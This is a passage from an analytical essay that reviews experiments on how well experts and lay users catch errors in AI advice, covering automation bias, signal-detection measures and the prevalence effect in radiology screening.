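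The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but the researchers edited its answers so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half classified each sound on their own, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

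Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the catch rate there was also 58.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's didn't help participants catch its errors. In the last block, those who decided first caught 52.1% of the errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6%. Judging by the spread of the scores, that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance, so the trial doesn't clearly show that deciding first did harm.

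In the last block, the participants' first classifications were about as accurate as in the earlier blocks, but their final classifications were worse than their first because some of them gave up correct answers. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this strong automation bias, in which people follow the system although they have attended to the evidence against it. In the weak form, they never consult that evidence. Divided attention is an unlikely explanation, since the participants sat in a quiet room with headphones and could replay each sound as often as they liked.

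Giving way was also fairly reasonable, given what they had read about the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time unaided and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when the two disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.96 \times 0.25}{0.96 \times 0.25 + 0.04 \times 0.75} \approx 0.89$$

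A doctor who trusts the 96% figure should therefore usually defer to the AI. How often the two disagreed was a better clue that the figure was wrong. This imaginary doctor would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 2.7 recordings in ten, but would disagree with an AI that was always wrong on 7.5 in ten. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In the group that decided first, participants' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system.

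The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation. The AI in the heart-sound trial gave a verdict without an explanation. Deciding first might protect people from a persuasive argument but not from deferring to an AI they believe is 96% accurate.

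The heart-sound results held when the researchers adjusted for years of work experience and self-rated skill at listening to hearts. This makes it unlikely that the results were due to the students alone. But it's weak evidence that experience gives no protection against wrong AI advice, because only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians, and they came from many specialties.

### Editing without correcting

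Doctors who review an AI's draft don't always correct its errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit every draft before sending it. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%.

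Those figures imply that physicians edited between a fifth and two fifths of the faulty drafts but left the error in. A hospital that measured oversight by how often physicians edited drafts would have counted those replies as successes. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

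*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. This low rate limits how many errors can reach patients, but professionals may be as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one.

Some experts fail to correct an error even when spotting it takes no expertise. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a provisional grade of 5 out of 10. The provisional grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too generous for the others, which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed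 the provisional grade to a colleague or to an algorithm, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

When the provisional grade was too harsh, teachers who attributed it to a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who attributed it to an algorithm. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The study's main figure, 22%, comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. When the grade was too generous, the attribution made no statistically detectable difference.

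Most of the failure to correct the grade had nothing to do with AI. The provisional grade was three points off, and teachers closed only about half of the gap even when it was labeled as a colleague's. They corrected overly generous grades even less, leaving them 1.94 points off with the human label and 1.82 with the AI label, perhaps because few teachers like to lower a student's grade to 2. Without the human label for comparison, all of this undercorrection would have looked like deference to AI.

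Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the AI label's effect to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. That explanation is doubtful because the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague whether its grade was harsh or generous.

The effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences are uncertain.

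Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots missed more problems than inexperienced ones when the automation failed to report them. Pilots who have flown for years without such a failure may have stopped looking for one. In an earlier simulation by Mosier's group, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

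These results are easier to reconcile if expertise mainly helps people notice faults. It helped the radiology residents, who had to recognise that a risk estimate didn't fit the findings. The teachers could read off the right grade and only had to act on it, so subject knowledge added nothing. The pilots had to check instruments without being prompted, and long experience of reliable equipment may make pilots less likely to do so.

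### Experts who reject good advice

Professionals sometimes follow AI advice too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which is a mistake when the two overlap. The doctor in the heart-sound calculation made the same assumption. If the doctor and the AI tend to make errors on the same recordings, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

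In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 heart ultrasounds with and without AI. Half of the scans showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI identified all of these. With its help the cardiologists worked faster, agreed with each other more and referred more appropriately, but their rate of correct diagnosis didn't improve. Sánchez describes a similar result on diagnostic reasoning, where GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

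Some experts may resist bad AI advice because they distrust all AI advice, which catches errors without requiring any skill. Distrust of algorithms seems to be strongest among highly trained experts, according to an essay covered by Medical Economics. This explanation doesn't fit the advanced breast-imaging residents, who also did well when the advice was sound.

The largest piece of counter-evidence is a randomised trial of PreA, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used PreA on their own first.

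The researchers checked whether the specialists were copying from the reports. They tried to classify clinical notes by whether the patient had used PreA, but did barely better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the groups' notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If the specialists had adopted PreA's conclusions wholesale, and those conclusions had differed systematically from their own, the two groups' notes should have differed detectably.

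The trial doesn't show that specialists catch PreA's errors, because the researchers didn't plant any. If the reports are usually right, a specialist who believes them and one who ignores them will write similar notes. Their notes will differ only in the few cases where a report is wrong, which are easy to miss in a comparison across all notes. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which would be enough to pick up its conclusion but not to check much of its reasoning.

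### Are the remaining misses few enough?

Tests that use errors planted by researchers may overstate how well professionals catch wrong AI advice, because an AI's own mistakes may be ones that a doctor would make too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied an AI's own mistakes in 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The cases were deliberately difficult. The doctor saw the AI's suggestions in some consultations, and in the others the AI ran unseen in the background. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

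When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong first diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it made that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so seeing the suggestion accounts for at most 17 points, and that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The 38.8% still weakens any safety claim that relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors, because it suggests that doctors and the AI often go wrong on the same patients. A doctor who would have made the mistake alone is unlikely to catch it in the AI's answer.

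The same doctors did better overall with the AI. The right diagnosis was among the three or fewer they submitted in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. As in Skitka's flight experiment, a poor catch rate is compatible with better results overall. Advice helps on balance when the gains from right answers outweigh the losses from wrong ones. Let $a_R$ be a person's accuracy when the AI is right, $a_W$ their accuracy when it is wrong, and $u$ their accuracy alone. The AI helps as long as its error rate stays below

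$$e^* = \frac{a_R - u}{a_R - a_W}$$

Dratsch's numbers give $a_R$ and $a_W$. For illustration, suppose that the most experienced radiologists would have been right 75% of the time alone and the least experienced 60%. The AI would then help the most experienced if it were wrong less than about 20% of the time, and the least experienced if it were wrong less than about 33%. The least experienced caught far fewer wrong suggestions, but they would gain more from the right ones. A developer could therefore truthfully say that beginners do better with the system than without it, even though they would miss most of its mistakes.

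A system's error rate can also rise without most users noticing, as it did in the heart-sound trial, and then the gains disappear. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites an experiment in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided level.

The advanced residents' result is the strongest evidence for expert review, but it rests on a small number of decisions. After wrong estimates, they chose the wrong next step in 8 of 75 cases. Only ten people made these decisions, so the decisions weren't independent, but even treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20% for the error rate. Atman and colleagues conclude that training level alone is unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard.

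How much such a miss rate matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and what its mistakes lead to. If an AI gave wrong advice in 20 of every 1,000 cases, doctors with the advanced residents' miss rate would let about two of the 20 through, while Dratsch's veterans would let through about 11. Even a catch rate that compares well with those in most of these experiments can leave patients with the wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drugs.

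Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. When the AI was 90% accurate, their participants did not meet the first standard because they overruled some of its correct answers. In the three later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than they had done without it.

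## How ordinary users do, alone and beside experts

Most professionals in those experiments judged finished AI advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache also influences the advice by what they mention or leave out.

### Where medical advice gets lost

The fullest evidence on this comes from the Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind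 their choice. Three groups had help from a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

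The transcripts show roughly where the loss arose. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%, or 68.6% on average. The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% therefore splits into two factors:

$$0.949 \times 0.72 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34$$

The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition about 72% as often when responding to users' messages as when given the full scenario. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at most half as often as their conversations did. The proportional drop was therefore larger after the chatbot had given a useful answer than before.

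Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added to it. One user describing gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar terms, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of the models' inconsistency, so the missing detail may not fully explain the different advice. But a doctor testing the model would probably have included that detail and so never seen the dangerous reply.

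Some of the errors came entirely from the models. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Users were poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Assuming that every condition they listed came from the chatbot, users dropped about 44% of its irrelevant suggestions and 32% of its relevant ones. The teaching experts who reviewed EduPanel's scores objected to faulty outputs just as often but to far fewer sound ones, so their d′ was 1.1, against about 0.3 for users. The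 comparison is rough because leaving a condition off a list is a weaker sign of rejection than a low rating, and some users must have listed ideas of their own.

A few participants oversaw the chatbot well. One redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and another seems to have held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it later. At the other extreme, one participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

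Having a model play the patient is cheaper than running a trial with more than a thousand people. Bean and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o the scenarios and telling it to consult each of the three models as a patient with no medical knowledge. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted the human scores for the course of action, and did not predict them at all for the conditions.

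The trial doesn't isolate the reason, but the simulated patients' uniformity is a clue. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. They were ten copies of one model, which has considerable medical knowledge even when it plays a patient. Human participants differed in what they thought worth mentioning, and several asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the chatbot's replies. Exam scores were no better at predicting how users would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

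The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now two years old. Newer models may well ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions. PreA, the chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, relies on such questions. Better models might also make fewer wrong suggestions, but it's less clear that they would help users tell the remaining wrong ones from the right ones. Bean and colleagues say it is uncertain whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users.

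### Following wrong answers

Unlike Bean and colleagues, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five. Participants could consult the chatbot (GPT-4o) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the intuitive wrong answer otherwise, each with a short justification.

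In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 didn't. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

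Even so, the chatbot helped overall. With half of its answers wrong, people with access to it averaged about 51% accuracy. By the formula for weighing gains against losses, it would have stopped helping only if it had been wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. Confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, more than accuracy did, and didn't fall significantly among people who had faced more wrong answers.

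Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person stays in charge of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that people adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The experiments measured people's answers and confidence, which is weaker evidence about what they recognised. Participants without the chatbot solved fewer than half of the puzzles, so anyone who expected the chatbot to do better had a sensible reason to follow it.

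Participants did better when they received payment and feedback. In the third experiment, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% instead of 12.4%. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, against 0.3 in the control group, so they had not just become more suspicious. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which mattered more. Ordinary users may have a strong incentive without quick feedback. Someone who acts on a chatbot's tax advice, for example, could lose a lot of money but may not learn for a year that the advice was wrong.

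*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a harsher test. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in writing because they expected a language model to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. From the second experiment on, participants saw recorded wrong answers from the model instead of live answers.

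Participants could always decline to answer, which matters for oversight because a user who can't check an answer can still refuse to rely on it. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The drop was similar when the answer appeared without anyone asking for it, from 35% to 1%.

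With no money at stake, people in the last three experiments answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI must have led participants to miss about two thirds of the questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Winning ten cents for a correct answer and losing ten for a wrong one improved accuracy with the AI by five to seven percentage points. Even then, people with the AI declined to answer at most 8% of the time.

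An AI that is almost always wrong is an unusual test. It gives no correct answers from which to calculate a false alarm rate, and the results can't distinguish people who are bad at spotting errors from people who trust AI because that usually works. If a chatbot were right about films 90% of the time, someone who copied every answer would score 90%, far above the 27.5% that people managed alone. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

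The errors in both studies were hard to resist, for different reasons. Shaw and Nave's wrong answers matched people's first intuition, though anyone could have checked them with a little arithmetic. People could check the film answers only from memory. Lay people did better in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), where the evidence was in front of them. The 295 participants saw 80 faces, half of them synthetic, chosen because most people in an earlier study had classified them correctly. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from humans, and half the predictions were wrong. The reported averages imply that participants rejected about 57% of the wrong predictions and 24% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.9. How often they followed a prediction didn't differ significantly between the AI and human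 labels.

### Users' judgment of their own competence

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues. The experiments suggest that people often don't know when a problem is too hard for them, so they may not ask for help that could protect them from following wrong answers. In the first, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on every one. They scored about 13, roughly three points more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had scored about 17.

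Strong and weak performers who used AI overestimated themselves by similar amounts, whereas without AI the least able people usually overestimate themselves the most. Users were highly confident whether or not an answer was right, so they had little sense of which answers were wrong. In a second experiment with 452 people, participants could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, but the gap between estimated and actual scores remained.

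ChatGPT on its own scored higher than the people who used it, partly because they sometimes overrode it when it was right. Most of them pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. A developer therefore can't assume that experienced users will know when to double-check, and can't find out how well users oversee a system by asking them.

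### Experts and lay people on similar tasks

Few experiments show experts and lay people the same faulty outputs. One of the closest, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gave the two groups different tasks. The 623 members of the public each saw 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI gave its opinion on every photograph and was wrong about two of them. The 153 primary care physicians saw photographs drawn from a pool of 34 conditions and named the disease in their own words, with advice from an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

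Wrong AI predictions lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6 points when given without an explanation and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them, but had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, but the physicians' accuracy also had very little room to fall.

| | Public | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
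| Task | Melanoma or mole | Name the disease |
| Right without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −15 to −21 points | About 0 |
| Implied accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49–55% | About 12% |

The last row assumes that each group would have done as well on the images that the AI got wrong as on the others. If we count a correct final answer as a catch, the public caught about four times as many of the AI's errors as the physicians did. This does not show that lay people are better overseers of skin diagnosis, because the public had only two options, so rejecting the wrong one gave them the right answer. A physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had 33 to choose from.

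The physicians' resilience is also less certain than it looks. Wrong predictions with explanations reduced the public's correct answers by about 30%. The same proportional drop among physicians would have been only 3.5 points. The study could easily have missed a drop that small, because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions and the sample was split between four types of explanation.

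Because the two tasks weren't comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants, who answered correctly only when the AI did, was about seven percentage points higher among students than physicians. Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. But this measure counts people as deferential even if they rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then chose another wrong one, so it partly reflects what students didn't know. The students also had some medical training already, so this isn't a comparison between physicians and patients.

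The two groups may differ most in how they respond to explanations. In Columbia DBMI's account of the published study, Xu says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, while clinicians did best with a prediction alone. Still, seeing the explained answer first raised the share of physicians who were deferential by 19 points.

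An older survey, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), also reports greater skill among experts. People without medical knowledge scored 78.67% when they classified skin lesions with the help of an AI's explanations, and medical specialists scored 91.26%. These scores measure image classification, not how many AI errors either group caught.

Few studies compare experts with ordinary users directly, so the best available substitute is to compare results from separate experiments. The public's rates in the table come from the averages above, and the experts are those who reviewed EduPanel's scores, mammogram ratings and estimates of breast cancer risk.

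| Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, medical suggestions (Bean and colleagues) | 44% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Public, puzzles, no pay or feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Public, puzzles, pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Public, faces (Pearson and colleagues) | 57% | 24% | 0.9 |
| Teaching experts, video scores | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
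| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Advanced radiology residents, risk estimates | 89% | 9% | 2.6 |

The table shows that the ranges for experts and lay people overlap, although the tasks differ too much to estimate users' performance from experts' results. Lay people with pay and feedback were about as sensitive on their puzzles as the teaching experts were on videos, and only the advanced residents clearly differed from the other groups. If expertise were enough to make someone a good overseer on any task, the difference between experts and lay people should be clearer.

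### Measured skill and job title

A developer who wants testers who resemble its users could match them by occupation or by how well they do the task. Results from Joint Activity Testing give reason for caution about both. In one such test, according to AI Frontiers, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, and with both the prediction and the notes.

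The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when they saw the AI's best predictions and 96% to 120% worse when they saw its most misleading ones. A 100% fall means that the ratings no longer separated the two kinds of patient, and a larger fall means that emergencies got lower ratings on average than other cases. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies three points higher on average, a 120% fall would leave emergencies rated 0.6 points lower than patients in no danger. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions didn't significantly change the results.

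The algorithm did badly on cases that the participants found easy on their own, yet they misjudged these patients when they saw its misleading predictions. A test of unaided skill would not have screened out people who then failed as overseers. The experiment included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether a licence helps.

Other evidence better supports measuring skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their similarity judgments with those of six face-recognition systems. People who scored higher on the test agreed more with the systems. Dobolyi argues that an organisation needs "a measure of how good a person is at this task" before it relies on that person to review matches.

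A reviewer can agree with a system often and still miss its errors. If a system is right about 95 of 100 pairs of faces, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95 times, while a reviewer who approved everything would agree 100 times and catch none of the five errors. Skilled people may also agree with a system because they find the same faces confusing, in which case their skill would help least on the pairs where the system fails. Choosing reviewers by their score on a face test is probably better than choosing them by job title, but the study doesn't test either method against actual errors.

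Trust in AI may be worth measuring as well. It predicted whether people followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments. Scores on a short intelligence test predicted this in the first experiment, where people with higher scores followed fewer wrong answers, but not in the second. In Pearson and colleagues' study, participants with AI guidance were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones if they had more positive attitudes to AI. Trust in other people made no such difference for participants with human guidance.

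People who trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more often, and developers should account for this when they average their results. Suppose half of a chatbot's users trust it, run into 70% of its errors and catch 10% of those. The other half are wary, run into the remaining 30% and catch 30% of them. In a test that gave every participant the same number of errors, the catch rate would be 20%. In actual use it would be 16%, because the trusting users run into most of the errors and are less likely to catch them.

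## Whether the test setting matters more than the person tested

On the human-factors view, testers do well partly because they have time, a quiet room and only one task. Other conditions also change when the same radiologist moves from a laboratory to a screening clinic. Half of the mammograms in the laboratory may show cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the clinic. In the laboratory, she knows that researchers will score her, and they have told her what to look for.

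Some differences favor the clinic, though. A mistake there could kill a patient, and the radiologist is doing the job she does every day.

### Why people miss rare faults

Researchers have studied the frequency of faults more closely than the other differences. People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

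Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when targets appear at most a tenth of the time, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in experts such as radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards.

Part of the effect is a reasonable change of threshold. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are faulty and $V$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, signal detection theory puts the best threshold at

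$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{1-p}{p} - \ln V\right]$$

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 who considers the two errors equally bad, so that $V$ is 1, the best threshold depends on how many outputs are faulty. If half are faulty, the best threshold is at the midpoint and the reviewer catches 82% of the faults. If one in 100 is faulty, the best threshold is so high that they catch only 5%. The drop comes from the lower fault rate, not from fatigue or laziness, and objecting more often would increase the reviewer's total errors. To get back to 82%, they would have to consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

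People in experiments don't move their thresholds nearly that far. But someone who finds interruptions annoying and has never seen an AI agent do damage has reason to move theirs in the same direction.

People also give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything, and some misses seem to happen because they press the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "absent" get faster at it and may give that answer too early. Someone who clicks "approve" all day could easily start to approve things too early as well.

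The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no more sensitive than having two people screen every image. Motivation may help somewhat, judging by the experiments in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

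### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

The best evidence that the effect occurs in experts at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen breast radiologists read them as if they belonged to new patients, and none reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in about three hours in a laboratory, where half of the cases they saw showed cancer.

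The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and the other eight were each found by at least one, so someone with the same training could see each of the 15.

The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. These rates put the threshold, c, at 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a difference in the direction expected from the prevalence effect. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 instead of 1.8. If only the threshold had changed, 17% of cancers would have been missed at a false alarm rate of 20%, not 30%. Hurry or interruptions might explain the rest of the difference, but so might chance, since 50 cancers are too few to estimate d′ precisely.

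Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. That leaves time pressure and distraction as possible causes. Someone designing a better test needs to know which of these was responsible, though a hospital that only wants to predict its own miss rate may not.

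Changing the setting multiplied the radiologists' misses by 2.5. For comparison, the least experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues missed about 1.5 times as many wrong AI suggestions as the most experienced. In the study by Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents missed about five times as many as advanced residents. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures exactly, but the setting can evidently matter as much as a lot of training, though training can sometimes matter more.

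In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues found instead that nine experienced radiologists did better, on average, reading mammograms in the clinic than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, they reread mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. Both sets contained more cancers than a clinic would normally see.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Gur and colleagues measured performance by sensitivity and specificity, the shares of cancers and of healthy women that the radiologists classified correctly. A radiologist who expects many cancers in a laboratory test may find more of them and still do worse overall, because she also recalls many more healthy women. The d′ values from the hospital experiment point the other way but are too uncertain to settle the question.

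The nine radiologists also differed from one another more in the laboratory than in the clinic, so a laboratory test can exaggerate how much it matters who does the checking. A developer who saw large differences between testers might conclude that oversight depends on finding the right people, even though the same people would have performed much more alike at work.

Laboratory results sometimes do predict performance in practice. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between radiologists' performance as a group on test sets and in actual clinical reporting, provided that the test included each woman's earlier images, which radiologists use for comparison. A test that gives people the materials they normally have might therefore predict a group's average performance fairly well, even if it can't identify the best performer.

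### Software that helped in studies but not in clinics

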